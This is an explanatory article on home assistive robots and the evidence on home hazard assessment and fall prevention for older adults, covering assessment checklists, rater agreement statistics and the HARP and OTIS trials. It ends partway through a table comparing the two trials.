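# Home assistive robots and domestic hazards for older adults

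## What are home assistive robots, and what does safety at home mean?

A home assistive robot moves around a home, or handles things in it, to help a person with household or care tasks. Some fetch drinks, some remind people to take medicine, and a few can unload a dishwasher while a human operator steers them. Much of the interest in them comes from the ageing population. The oldest American baby boomers turned 80 in 2026, and low pay and heavy workloads have left the United States short of home care aides, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press wire story.

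A home hazard is a feature of the home, or a way of using it, that raises a resident's chance of injury, such as a loose rug, a dark stair, or a pan left on a lit stove. Older adults, defined in most of the research as people aged 65 or over, suffer many of these injuries, and falls are the most common cause. A robot that is in the home all day could notice a hazard when nobody else is there to see it, but it could also create one, for example by leaving a bucket in the hallway.

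### The robots of late 2026

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technology into five groups. Socially assistive robots help through talk and encouragement, for instance by leading exercises. Assistive robots, which include robotic arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons, help with physical tasks such as eating, washing and getting about. Clinicians or carers control teleoperated robots remotely. Service robots handle deliveries and disinfection. Ambient intelligence systems use wearable devices and fixed sensors (cameras, radar, pressure mats) to monitor a person in the background, though they are not strictly robots. Products often fit more than one group.

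The robot in the ABC News story illustrates the overlap. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. His wife Brenda, also 59, uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after him. The couple could not find enough home care workers in New Hampshire, so Brenda wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs. The couple received a Stretch 4 instead, a wheeled robot that people in Begum's focus groups compared to a coat hanger. Several times a day it leaves its charging station, asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

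*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), Fortune's printing of the same wire story, explains more about how the robot works. It combines its own cameras and sensors with others around the apartment to work out where it is and who is in the room. It prompts Brian to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. Its telescoping gripper can fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw, but every task on Brian's care protocol is a reminder or an instruction. These prompts are enough that Brenda can now go out for groceries, leaving her husband alone with the robot for an hour or so. The story does not mention what the robot would do if he fell or left a burner on.

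This is one household, supported by a university laboratory and younger than most older adults in the research. Ordinary buyers cannot yet copy the arrangement. The robot's maker, Hello Robot, released Stretch 4 in May 2026 at $29,950 and aims it at researchers and developers. The company's *Stretch Assist* page for disabled users and their carers states that the robot is not yet on sale for individual use. The company offers a small number of people a home trial with its engineers and an occupational therapist, a health professional who helps people carry out daily activities safely by changing the task, the home or the equipment.

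Humanoid robots get more attention but do less. The robotics company 1X took advance orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised to ship the first ones to homes in 2026. Fortune (2026) lists unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among its tasks, but adds that it sometimes falls over and that it did none of the jobs in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test autonomously. According to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, human operators were to control the first robots part of the time, and 1X was still refining help for elderly and disabled people. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described NEO's hands as having touch sensing and force control, but judged that the robot still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

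*Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Hubei Giga World Robot Co, a company in Wuhan, planned to send 100 humanoids to households for a free trial from the third quarter of 2026. Humanoids can trip, a problem that wheeled robots mostly avoid. This matters for older people because O'Brien counts a humanoid's fall as a physical danger to anyone who cannot move out of the way quickly.

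Many older people have a smart speaker, and tabletop companions such as ElliQ extend the same idea with a swivelling body. These devices only partly fit the definition above because they neither travel around the home nor carry anything, but they matter for safety because they can talk to a person and pass on a message. *潮声丨和机器人做三年“室友* (张 and 陈, 2026) describes a project in Hangzhou that put two companion robots into each of 30 older people's households in early August 2026. Most of the participants live alone or without their children. One robot plays board games with a small arm; the other, shaped like a dog, tells stories and answers questions. After a month most participants could use the devices unaided, and some did not want to give them back. But one user found the talking dog too quiet to hear well, and it sometimes misunderstood people with an accent, as many of the participants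 have. People used it less after a few failed exchanges, and a device with these problems could also mishear a call for help.

A robot that could do most of the housework is still some way off, and experts disagree about how far. *What “Safe Robot” Means* quotes Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in "between 5 to 10 years" (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). Three years earlier, Tan would have said "Probably not in my lifetime". Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, expects to wait twenty or thirty years before robots do the chores at home, according to *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’* (Shao, 2026). The forecasts differ partly because robots in daily life is a looser target than robots that do the housework. But Hurst also points to obstacles that better AI models may not remove on their own: simulations miss some of what happens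 when a robot handles real objects, and insurers and regulators will need time before they accept machines that touch people.

Private homes make all of this harder, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call them an "extreme" setting for robots. Floor plans, lighting and clutter differ between homes and change over time, pets and visitors come and go, and a walking frame may be in a different place each day. A care home has staff who can reset a stuck machine or answer an alarm, but in a private home visits are often far apart, and the only person present may be the one who needs help.

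### How often older adults fall

Researchers define a fall as an unexpected event in which a person comes to rest on the ground, the floor or a lower level. According to *Older Adult Falls Data* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, more than 14 million older adults in the United States, or one in four, report falling each year. About 37% of those who fall report an injury that needed medical treatment or restricted their activity for at least a day. The CDC estimates nine million such injuries a year.

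According to the CDC, falls among older people cause about 3 million emergency department visits and 1 million hospital stays a year. Nearly 319,000 older people a year are hospitalized with a hip fracture, and falls cause 88% of emergency visits and hospital stays for that injury. *Older Adult Falls*, published by the National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, gives newer counts of over 3.85 million people treated in emergency departments in 2023 and 43,020 deaths in 2024.

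Deaths have risen by 51% in ten years, according to the Council's figures. A growing older population explains only part of that rise, because the CDC's age-adjusted death rate also rose, from 64.7 per 100,000 older adults in 2018 to 78.4 in 2024.

The CDC also says that one fall in ten causes an injury of the kind described above, but this figure is probably the share of all older adults who are hurt in a fall each year. About a quarter of older adults fall each year and 37% of those who fall are hurt, which comes to roughly one in ten of all older adults. If only one fall in ten caused an injury, nine million injuries would imply ninety million falls a year, or more than six for every person who fell.

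None of these numbers measures the harm caused by home hazards. The CDC's totals cover falls wherever they happen, and its list of risk factors includes weak legs, poor eyesight and sedative medicines as well as uneven steps, throw rugs and clutter. Most falls involve several of these factors, so only trials can show how much harm a safer home can prevent.

### Collision safety and semantic safety

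For most of the history of robotics, safety has meant preventing harmful physical contact, such as a robot running into someone, squeezing a hand too hard or toppling onto a person. Robot safety standards deal largely with such harm, but even this problem is not yet solved in homes. Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, told The Robot Report that today's robots are "fairly blind and dumb about people" and often cannot see a pet or a child behind them. The company's Stretch 4 robot has two lidars, which measure distance with laser light, and several wide-angle cameras to reduce those blind spots.

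Semantic safety covers harm that a robot can foresee only by understanding what objects, people and situations mean. Rachman and colleagues open their essay with a request that someone might make of a care robot in 2036: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The water could scald the bather even if the robot touched nobody and its path was clear, so force sensors and collision avoidance would not prevent the injury. To prevent it, the robot's control system has to link "toasty" to a temperature that is safe for this particular bather, who may have little feeling in the feet or be unable to climb out quickly.

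Reliability matters for both kinds of safety. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes in a kitchen do only minor damage, such as breaking a plate, but some endanger the resident by leaving water on the floor or the gas on.

### Four roles for a robot

How much a robot needs to understand depends on what a household expects of it. The four roles below are a working division, not an established classification.

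1. Doing chores without creating hazards. A robot that mops the bathroom at ten in the evening may leave a wet floor for someone who gets up at midnight. Any robot that does housework has this role, whatever else its owner bought it for.

2. Finding hazards. The robot notices that the edge of a rug has curled up or that the bulb over the stairs has gone. Occupational therapists already do this with structured assessment tools, so there is a human standard to compare against.

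3. Removing hazards. The robot picks up the trailing cable or wipes up the spill. This takes a capable arm, and also some restraint: a walking frame in the middle of the bedroom looks like clutter and may be exactly where its owner needs it at night.

4. Advising or calling a person. The robot tells the resident about the rug, messages a daughter, or calls for help after a fall. A device with no arm or wheels can do this much.

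The consequences of an error depend on the robot's role. A robot that reports a hazard where there is none wastes someone's attention, while one that removes a harmless object has moved a person's belongings and may have created a new danger. False reports also add up, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that care staff may switch off a system whose alerts burden them, even if it works technically. They propose counting false alarms per day when testing a system.

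In September 2026, a research institute at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 104 people aged 65 and over who lived in the community about the roles they wanted care robots to fill. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reported that demand was highest for help with emergencies and safety. Safety checks while using the toilet or bathing were wanted by 32.7%, and 30.8% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night. The same share wanted a robot to respond to problems of cognitive decline such as gas, unlocked doors and wandering. The sample is small and the figures are too close to rank, but all three roles involve watching over a person rather than doing housework. Some respondents also had concerns about robots. 41.3% thought one would be hard to use, 31.7% disliked the idea of one touching them, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit them.

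### Measures used in the research

Fall-prevention trials usually report a rate ratio, which is the number of falls per person-year in the treated group divided by that in the comparison group. If the treated group has 0.6 falls per person-year and the comparison group has 0.8, the rate ratio is 0.75, or 25% fewer falls. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. When the interval around a rate ratio includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the treatment makes no difference.

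Two other measures describe agreement between raters, such as two therapists who inspect the same home. Kappa applies when the raters sort things into categories ("hazard" or "no hazard"), and it corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two therapists each mark half of 100 items as hazards and agree on 80 of them. Chance would give agreement on 50, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The intraclass correlation does a similar job for numerical scores: it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the homes, as opposed to disagreement between raters and other error.

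Precision and recall measure how well a person or a machine detects things. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazards, and recall is the share of the hazards present that are flagged. A robot that flags ten items in a flat with twenty hazards, and is right about eight, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. It has raised two false alarms and missed twelve hazards.

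## How do clinicians check a home for hazards?

A home hazard assessment is a structured inspection, usually done by an occupational therapist with a validated tool, meaning a checklist that researchers have tested for consistency and relevance. *A need to improve the assessment of environmental hazards for falls*, a literature review, covers 122 studies that included such inspections. Occupational therapists did them in 37% of the studies, nurses in 23%, and residents or their relatives in 15%. Only 40% of the studies specified that the assessors had training or experience.

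### What happens on a home visit

Cockayne, Pighills and colleagues (2018) describe a typical visit in *Can occupational therapist-led home environmental assessment prevent falls in older people?*, their plan for an English trial called OTIS. The visit takes about two hours, but the therapist can split it over two days if the resident finds it too demanding. The therapist first asks about past falls, daily routines, which parts of the home the resident uses, what risks they take and what they have already changed. Then, in the Timed Up and Go test, the therapist times the resident as they get up from a chair, walk three metres, turn round, walk back and sit down.

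The therapist and resident then go through the home together, and the therapist watches how the resident manages in it. Hasegawa, Yamaga and colleagues (2025) describe one such visit in Japan in *Preventing Falls Among Older Adults Through Technology-Based Home Safety Assessment*. The therapist observed a woman in her early 80s going about her usual activities indoors and outdoors. She had Alzheimer's disease, so her family answered the questions she could not.

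Some hazards show up only when the resident moves. For example, the OTIS checklist in the *Occupational Therapist Booklet* (2016) from NIHR, a British public funder of health research, has a box for a resident who leans on unstable furniture to get in or out of bed. A therapist who checked the bedroom without the resident there would see only a bedside table. For each item, the therapist ticks the hazards present or marks "no hazard" or "not relevant" (for instance, when a home has no stairs).

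After completing the checklist, the therapist and resident discuss each hazard, look for solutions and agree on a list of recommendations. The therapist removes what hazards they can on the spot and refers the rest to a handyman or an equipment service. In *A feasibility study to prevent falls in older people*, a British trial with people who had poor sight, the therapist brought light bulbs, non-slip matting and bright orange tape for the edges of steps, because participants might have struggled to fit these safely themselves. Grab rails and other larger changes were arranged through the National Health Service.

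Four to six weeks after an OTIS visit, someone phones the resident. According to the NIHR booklet, the caller should check whether the equipment has arrived, fits and is in use. The caller should also check which recommendations the resident has followed fully, partly or not at all, and whether the resident has had any falls.

### HOME FAST

The Home Falls and Accidents Screening Tool (HOME FAST) is a 25-question checklist by Lynette Mackenzie, an occupational therapy researcher at the University of Sydney, and colleagues. Each "no" adds one point, so scores run from 0 to 25, and a higher score means more hazards. Wilson, Arena and Boright (2022), in *State of the Art Physiotherapist-Led Approaches to Safe Aging in Place*, estimate that a professional needs 30 to 45 minutes to complete it.

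Romli, Mackenzie and colleagues (2021), in *Home Hazards With Fear of Falling*, divide the questions into 14 about the physical home and 11 about how the person functions in it. The questions also fall into seven domains:

| Domain | Physical home (14 items) | Person's functioning (11 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Flooring | Clear walkways; sound floor coverings; non-slip floors; fixed mats | |
| Furniture | | Getting in and out of bed; getting up from an armchair |
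| Lighting | Bright rooms; a light within reach of the bed; lit paths and entrances | |
| Bathroom | Grab rails; slip-resistant mats; toilet near the bedroom | Using the toilet, the bath and the shower |
| Storage | | Reaching things in the kitchen; carrying meals |
| Stairs | Rails indoors; rails outdoors; visible step edges | Going up and down |
| Mobility | Outdoor paths in good repair | Using the entrance door; footwear; looking after pets |

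Each question on the form has a definition that the rater uses to decide the answer. In the *Home Falls and Accidents Screening Tool* (2022), a copy of the form from WIHD, an American disability institute, the answer to "Is the toilet in close proximity to the bedroom?" is yes only if the resident passes through no more than two doorways to reach it, including the bedroom's own. Everyday kitchen items should be between knee and shoulder height. A resident who is barefoot when the rater visits scores a point for footwear.

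Some of these definitions need interpretation despite being exact, which makes them harder to automate. A room passes on lighting if its bulbs add up to more than 75 watts or it has fluorescent lighting, with no shadows or excess glare. The wattage rule makes sense for incandescent bulbs, but a modern LED lamp can light a room well on a fraction of that power. A rater who applied the rule literally would mark that room as a hazard.

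The answer to the question about stairs, "yes" or "no", depends on the resident as well as the staircase. The steps must be regular and deep enough for a firm footing, but the rater must also consider whether the person is likely to get breathless, has lost feeling in the feet or has foot drop (difficulty lifting the front of the foot).

Each item adds one point to the total, whether it is a missing stair rail or a dog that gets underfoot. An Australian study put the threshold for high risk at 9 points, while a study in Asia put it at 6. Romli and colleagues found an average of 5.23 hazards in the homes of 1,489 Malaysians aged 55 and over. They warn that such a short list may miss hazards that a fuller assessment would find, and suggest the Westmead tool for the fuller assessment.

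### The Westmead Home Safety Assessment

Lindy Clemson, another occupational therapy researcher at the University of Sydney, published the Westmead Home Safety Assessment in 1997. The form covers the home from the garden gate to the clothes line and lists specific hazards to tick under each item. A therapist can mark a floor mat as small and light, slippery, loose or curled at the edges. The entry for indoor space includes cords across walkways, unsuitable objects that the resident uses for support, and where a walking aid is kept when not in use. Under medicines, the therapist can record that the resident struggles to open containers or cannot read the instructions, and under emergency alarms, that the resident has no plan for calling help.

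Published descriptions disagree about the tool's length. *Development of the Japanese version of the Westmead Home Safety Assessment* (Hasegawa and Kamimura, 2018) gives the original 72 items, whereas Cockayne and colleagues call it a 57-item checklist. Both numbers are right because the tool has two layouts with almost the same content. Both layouts have 15 sections, but the 57-item OTIS form puts twelve kitchen entries, such as the sink, the fridge and the oven, under one heading, which accounts for 11 of the 15 missing items. It also combines several handrail and bathroom entries. The OTIS booklet labels its checklist "long form", so it is not the short form listed by StatPearls, a medical reference site.

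Both layouts take time to learn. The OTIS form carries a notice that it is valid only when used by people who have completed an online training module, and Hasegawa and Kamimura gave their therapists four hours of lectures followed by supervised practice.

The hazards found with the tool depend heavily on local housing. Hasegawa and Kamimura's expert rater marked indoor steps as hazardous in 58% of 50 Japanese homes and the bath in 50%. In an Australian study of 257 older people that they cite, the figures were 5% and 4%, and the most common hazards were floor mats (30%) and pets (28%). The Japanese participants were frailer than average, and many were about to leave hospital, which probably explains part of the gap. But Japanese houses also tend to have many indoor steps and high-sided baths, so a list of typical hazards based on Australian homes would be a poor guide to Japanese ones.

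### Self-report forms and tools for particular groups

An older person can also complete a version of HOME FAST alone, which Wilson and colleagues estimate takes about 15 minutes. Ferreira, da Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of HOME FAST BRAZIL*, describe it as 20 questions with 97 yes-or-no parts. A scoring method converts the answers back into the original 25 items. Residents can report habits that a therapist on a daytime visit would not see. Of the 50 Brazilians in their study, 68% did not switch on a light when they got up at night, and 58% climbed on a stool or something similar to reach kitchen utensils.

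The same study suggests that the threshold of 9 may be too low for this version, or at least for these homes, because 88% of the participants reached it. A screening tool that classifies nearly everyone as high risk does little to help a health service decide whom to visit first.

The Home Safety Self-Assessment Tool is a public checklist for residents and carers. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, an American rehabilitation hospital that catalogues such tools, warns that people may under-report hazards because they know little about home safety or do not recognise a risk.

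Clinicians need to ask different questions when a person has dementia. According to *SAFER HOME assessment* (2022), a paper on a rival tool, Westmead focuses on falls and gives less attention to safety problems that come with cognitive impairment. The Home Environmental Assessment Protocol (HEAP) is for people with dementia who live at home, and its items include pressure gates at the top and bottom of the stairs. The literature survey of hazard assessments found only one other tool that researchers had tailored to its users' needs, a checklist for people with poor sight that concentrates on lighting and visual cues.

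### How far two raters agree

Two raters can have a fairly high kappa and still disagree often. Suppose two therapists, A and B, go through a 100-item checklist in the same home. They agree that 20 items are hazards and 65 are not. Only A marks another 10 as hazards, and only B marks the remaining 5.

They agree on 85 items, so pₒ = 0.85. A has marked 30 hazards in all and B has marked 25. If each had scattered those marks at random, both would have said "hazard" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the items and "no hazard" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Adding the two gives pₑ = 0.60, and so:

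κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, or about 0.63

On the scale that Hasegawa and Kamimura use, anything between 0.40 and 0.75 is "fair to good". Yet these two therapists would give the resident noticeably different lists. Together they marked 35 items as hazards, but only 20 of those were on both lists. If A's list is treated as correct, B has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.80. If B's list is treated as correct instead, the two values swap for A.

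One therapist's list is therefore a weak answer key for the hazards in a home. A robot scored only against A's list would lose points for reporting hazards that B listed but A did not. A better key would combine several therapists' lists and separate the items they all marked from those they disputed. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding from any of these studies.

Trained assessors often agree closely about the hazards in a home. In Hasegawa and Kamimura's study, a therapist and one of the developers of the tool's Japanese version inspected each of the 50 homes at the same time but scored them independently. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 or higher for 48 of the 71 items and between 0.40 and 0.75 for another 18. It could not be calculated for the remaining five because neither assessor found a hazard. Agreement was similar for the original Australian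 version, with 65 items above 0.40. It may be somewhat lower in ordinary practice, since the developer had helped to train the therapists.

Lighting had the lowest kappa, 0.46. The therapists found a lighting hazard in five homes and the developer in three. Those counts and the kappa imply that they agreed on two homes and disagreed on four. Their raw agreement was still 92%, because neither found a lighting hazard in the other 44 homes. When most homes are free of a hazard, high raw agreement is weak evidence that raters can spot it.

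Agreement between raters is similar for HOME FAST. Romli and colleagues cite kappas of 0.62 to 0.85. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessment of Risk of Fall in the Home Environment* that pairs of investigators using their Korean revision agreed on 92% to 100% of ratings for each item across 20 homes.

In *The Vietnamese version of the Home Falls and Accidents Screening Tool* (Mackenzie, Le and colleagues, 2023), six health professionals scored one home and six scored another. The intraclass correlations were high, at 0.94 and 0.95, but totals for the first home ranged from 8 to 14, so one rater placed the resident below the Australian threshold of 9 while others placed them well above it. A correlation from a single home probably reflects agreement about which of the 25 items were hazards, and it cannot show how well the tool distinguishes safe homes from dangerous ones. Raters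 had the most trouble with bathroom items, partly because traditional Vietnamese homes rarely have a bathtub.

### Do residents see the same hazards?

Wittayapun, Nawarat and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of the 44-question Home Fall Hazard Assessment Tool*, asked 51 older people in Thailand, their 51 caregivers and five village health volunteers to complete a Thai checklist separately. The older people reported 6.65 hazards on average, caregivers 5.37 and volunteers 4.88. The researchers suggest that older people pay more attention to fall risks because they worry more about falling. They may also know about problems that others cannot see, such as a light too dim for their own eyes.

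The intraclass correlation across the three groups was 0.74, which the authors class as moderate. This figure is for the average of all three ratings. The standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.49 for one person's rating, just inside the range they call poor. The participants received an explanation of the method but no training. Because the village volunteers were not occupational therapists, the study does not directly measure agreement between residents and professionals.

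In *A self-assessment tool was reliable in identifying hazards*, Morgan, DeVito and colleagues had 52 women aged 67 to 97 check their own homes, and trained observers check the same homes independently. Agreement, measured by kappa, was good to excellent for most hazards. Residents' reports evidently have some value, though agreement seems to depend on what the question is about. A missing grab rail is easy to identify, but Wittayapun and colleagues note that Morgan's participants and observers had trouble judging whether the lighting was suitable for activities.

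People checking the same home can also count similar numbers of hazards but mark different ones. In *Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired*, an expert found an average of 35.7 hazards per home across 20 homes, and two non-experts found 33.2 and 32.3. These averages alone don't show whether the three people marked the same hazards.

Self-report forms can also miss hazards, even when the answers are consistent. Ferreira and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.83 between two raters, but the raters were interviewers who asked the same person the same questions 40 minutes apart, away from the home. The correlation shows that people repeat their answers, and a resident who has stopped noticing a loose rug would leave it out both times.

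### Assessment by photo and video

Remote assessment saves travel and gives a therapist roughly what a robot's camera would capture. Ainuddin, Romli and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Reliability of the Home Falls and Accidents Screening Tool*, tested remote assessment in the homes of Malaysian stroke survivors, most of them younger than 65. One researcher scored each home in person while an assistant with no training in the screening tool (HOME FAST) took photographs and video on a smartphone. Twenty occupational therapists later scored ten of the homes from the recordings.

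Average total scores were similar, at 9.39 from video versus 9.73 on site, and 9.83 from photographs versus 10.51 on site. Scores for individual homes agreed less closely. Their correlation with the on-site score was 0.48 for video and 0.34 for photographs. A therapist working from video could score a home about five points higher or lower than the on-site rater, and one working from photographs could differ by up to six or seven. The scale separates risk groups at a threshold of 9, so an error this large could easily move a resident from one group to the other.

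The paper emphasises a more favourable figure, an AC1 of 0.91 for both methods. AC1 is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. This figure deserves little weight because the paper also reports an AC1 of 0.90 for slippery floors in photographs, where raw agreement was only 54%. Correcting for chance cannot raise an agreement figure, so the two numbers cannot describe the same comparison. Raw agreement for photographs ranged from 46% for outdoor paths to 95% for indoor stair rails.

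The errors were partly due to the limits of photographs. The therapists could not judge from them how slippery a floor was, or how dark a path would be at night when the assistant had filmed it in daylight. Some shots also missed the angle they needed. A second recording after dark and a wide-angle lens would help with the lighting and the angles, but slipperiness would still be hard to see.

On a live video call, the therapist can ask for another angle or ask the resident to show how they get into the bath. Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) tried this with the woman described earlier. Her family held the phone while a second therapist, who had not seen the results of the home visit, gave instructions. The call took about an hour including setup, compared with two hours for the visit including travel. The researchers report that the two assessments agreed on 50 of 52 relevant items, but their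 table lists three disagreements (a doorway, the handrails on indoor steps and a floor cushion), which would make it 49. Either figure is far better than the Malaysian photographs achieved, but it comes from one home where relatives were available to film.

### How well do scores predict falls?

Romli and colleagues describe the predictive validity of HOME FAST as "strong" and cite an odds ratio of 1.016. This presumably means that each additional hazard multiplies the odds of a fall by 1.016, so ten extra hazards would raise the odds by about 17%. The result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but the effect is too small to help a family much in predicting whether a particular person will fall.

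Studies that compare hazards and falls at a single point in time have generally found no significant link, according to a review that Romli and colleagues cite. One reason may be that the hazards in a home can change after a fall. A family may remove a rug after someone trips on it, so the home looks safe when the researcher arrives. An injury can also make it hazardous to use a bed or staircase that used to be safe.

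Fear of falling may change homes in the same way. In the Malaysian cohort, people who were very afraid of falling had slightly fewer physical hazards than people with no fear (3.77 against 3.86) but more difficulties with functioning (1.63 against 1.31). The total score combines these two parts and had no significant association with fear, because the differences offset each other. Romli and colleagues suggest that fearful people or their relatives had already removed some of the physical hazards.

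A 44-question Thai checklist predicted falls much better. *Predictive validity of three home fall hazard assessment tools for older adults* assessed 450 people aged 60 and over in Thailand and recorded their falls for a year. The checklist flagged 93% of the people who fell (a sensitivity of 0.93) and passed 72% of those who did not (a specificity of 0.72).

These figures are probably too optimistic. The researchers cut the checklist from 69 questions to 44 after the falls had happened, using a statistical procedure that selects the questions that best predict the outcome. A checklist chosen this way will nearly always perform well on the people used to choose it, so a fair test needs a new group. The later study by Wittayapun and colleagues was not such a test, but its results are discouraging. The threshold for high risk was 18 points, and residents averaged 6.65. If both studies scored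 the checklist the same way, it would have flagged almost nobody, although 14 of the 51 residents had fallen in the previous six months.

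## Does removing home hazards prevent falls?

Removing home hazards prevents falls on average, and the benefit seems largest for people who already fall often. But a large English trial of visits by occupational therapists found no benefit among people who had fallen or feared falling, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this result.

### The pooled evidence

The main summary of the evidence comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. Clemson, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental interventions for preventing falls in older people living in the community*, combined 22 randomised trials from ten countries. The 8,463 participants were 78 years old on average. Fourteen of the trials tested hazard reduction, in which someone inspects the home and then changes either the home itself (non-slip strips on steps, for example) or the way the resident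 uses it. The rest tested measures such as new glasses and special footwear. Twelve of the hazard-reduction trials supplied fall rates:

| Participants | Trials | People | Falls per 1,000 people a year without the programme | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Fewer falls per 1,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 5,293 | 1,319 | 0.74 (0.61 to 0.91) | 343 |
| Selected for higher risk | 9 | 1,513 | 1,847 | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.70) | 702 |
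| Not selected for risk | 6 | 3,780 | | 1.05 (0.96 to 1.16) | No reduction found |

Hazard reduction has a smaller effect on the number of people who fall than on the number of falls. In a year, 519 of every 1,000 people would normally fall at least once, and hazard reduction lowers that number by 57. Much of the benefit must therefore come from preventing repeat falls.

It is much less clear whether hazard reduction prevents serious injuries. Clemson and colleagues found a rate ratio of 0.91 for falls that needed medical attention, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.43, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a large increase. For hospital admissions after a fall, they found only three trials with 325 people in total, which is too little data to draw a conclusion, according to Cochrane's press release.

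The abstract's figure for fractures is probably mislabelled, which would make it less conclusive than it looks. It gives a risk ratio of 1.00 with an interval of 0.98 to 1.02, based on two trials with 1,668 people. These must be the English trial, OTIS, and a German one, because they are the only hazard-reduction trials with fracture outcomes in *Evidence reviews for prevention of falls in community care settings* (2024) by NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. In OTIS, 16 of the 430 people offered a visit broke a bone, as did 38 of the 901 others. That gives a risk ratio of 0.88 with an interval of roughly 0.50 to 1.56, and adding a few hundred people from Germany could not narrow it to 2% either way. The published interval would fit a ratio calculated from the people who did *not* break a bone, which stays close to 1 when fractures are rare. If so, the trials do not rule out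 a substantial increase or decrease in fractures.

### The HARP trial in St Louis

*Home Hazard Removal to Reduce Falls Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Stark, Keglovits and colleagues, 2021) tested a programme called HARP with 310 people aged 65 and over. All had fallen in the past year or worried about falling, and all used a local agency that provides older people with services such as meals and transport. Half received HARP, and the other half received the agency's usual care, which consists of a yearly assessment and referrals to other services.

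In the first session, an occupational therapy practitioner looked for hazards and unsafe habits with the Westmead checklist and agreed a plan with the resident. The second session was for carrying out the plan, which might mean sticking non-slip tape in the bathtub or bringing in a contractor to fit grab bars that the study supplied. A third visit followed if work remained. Six months after the first visit, the practitioner returned to check for new hazards and fix problems with the earlier changes. The initial visits took two and a half hours on average, and the return visit took another hour and three quarters.

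Participants reported that 91% of the recommended modifications were still in use after a year. The average number of hazards in their homes fell from 10.0 to 4.5 by the six-month visit, and 44% of participants had made further changes of their own.

HARP did not delay people's first fall, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. The hazard ratio was 0.90, meaning people in the HARP group were about 10% less likely to have their first fall at any given time, but the confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.27. By the end of the year, 50% of the HARP group and 53% of the comparison group had fallen.

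The groups differed much more in their total number of falls. The HARP group had 201 falls (1.5 per person-year), and the comparison group had 316 (2.3 per person-year). After adjustment for balance and strength, the rate ratio was 0.62 (0.40 to 0.95). The two results are compatible because time to first fall does not reflect later falls, and HARP may mainly have helped people who would otherwise have fallen repeatedly.

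There are reasons to be cautious about the 38% reduction, though. It was a secondary outcome, and the other secondary outcomes (daily activities, confidence about not falling and quality of life) showed no difference. A few people also had a large effect on the totals. Six people in the comparison group fell ten or more times, accounting for at least 60 of the 316 falls, while two people in the HARP group fell that often.

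The comparison group's homes also had more hazards at the start, with an average of 16.1 compared with 10.0 in the HARP group's homes, according to the table of starting characteristics. Stark and colleagues nevertheless describe the groups as similar apart from gait and balance, which were worse in the HARP group. A gap that large in hazards is very unlikely to arise by chance in groups of 155. If hazards cause falls, the comparison group would probably have fallen more often even if neither group had received the programme.

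### The OTIS trial in England

OTIS, reported in *Home hazard assessment and environmental modification to prevent falls in older people* (Cockayne, Pighills and colleagues, 2021), was more than four times as large. The researchers recruited 1,331 people aged 65 and over who had fallen in the past year or feared falling. Their average age was 80, and 75% had fallen in the past year. The researchers offered 430 participants a visit from an occupational therapist, and 89% of those received one. Everyone got a leaflet on preventing falls and kept a monthly calendar of any falls.

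The therapists used the same Westmead tool as HARP, but they made only one visit. It lasted about an hour, half as long as planned.

The visits did not reduce falls. The visited group had slightly more falls, with a rate ratio of 1.17 (0.99 to 1.38), and almost the same proportion of each group fell at least once (57.0% and 56.2%).

Part of the apparent increase comes from one person in the visited group who reported 94 falls. Without that person, the raw ratio between the groups' fall rates would drop from about 1.2 to about 1.1. The person had Parkinson's disease, which happened to be more common in the visited group, and adjusting for the disease lowered the rate ratio to 1.11 (0.94 to 1.31). Even after this adjustment, the interval extends only to a 6% reduction in falls.

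Cockayne and colleagues suggest that the visited group might have reported more falls because the visit made people more careful about recording them, or because it made people feel safer and take more risks. Participants in both trials knew whether they had received the programme and reported their own falls. In HARP, this could have led the programme group to report too few falls, since people grateful for new grab bars may be less likely to mention a stumble.

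### Why the two trials might differ

The trials recruited people in similar ways and used the same checklist, so the explanation may be what happened during and after the visits.

| | HARP | OTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 75 | 80 |
| Entry rule | Fall or worry about falling, and already using services for older people | Fall or fear of falling |
| Visits | Two or three, plus one at six months | One |
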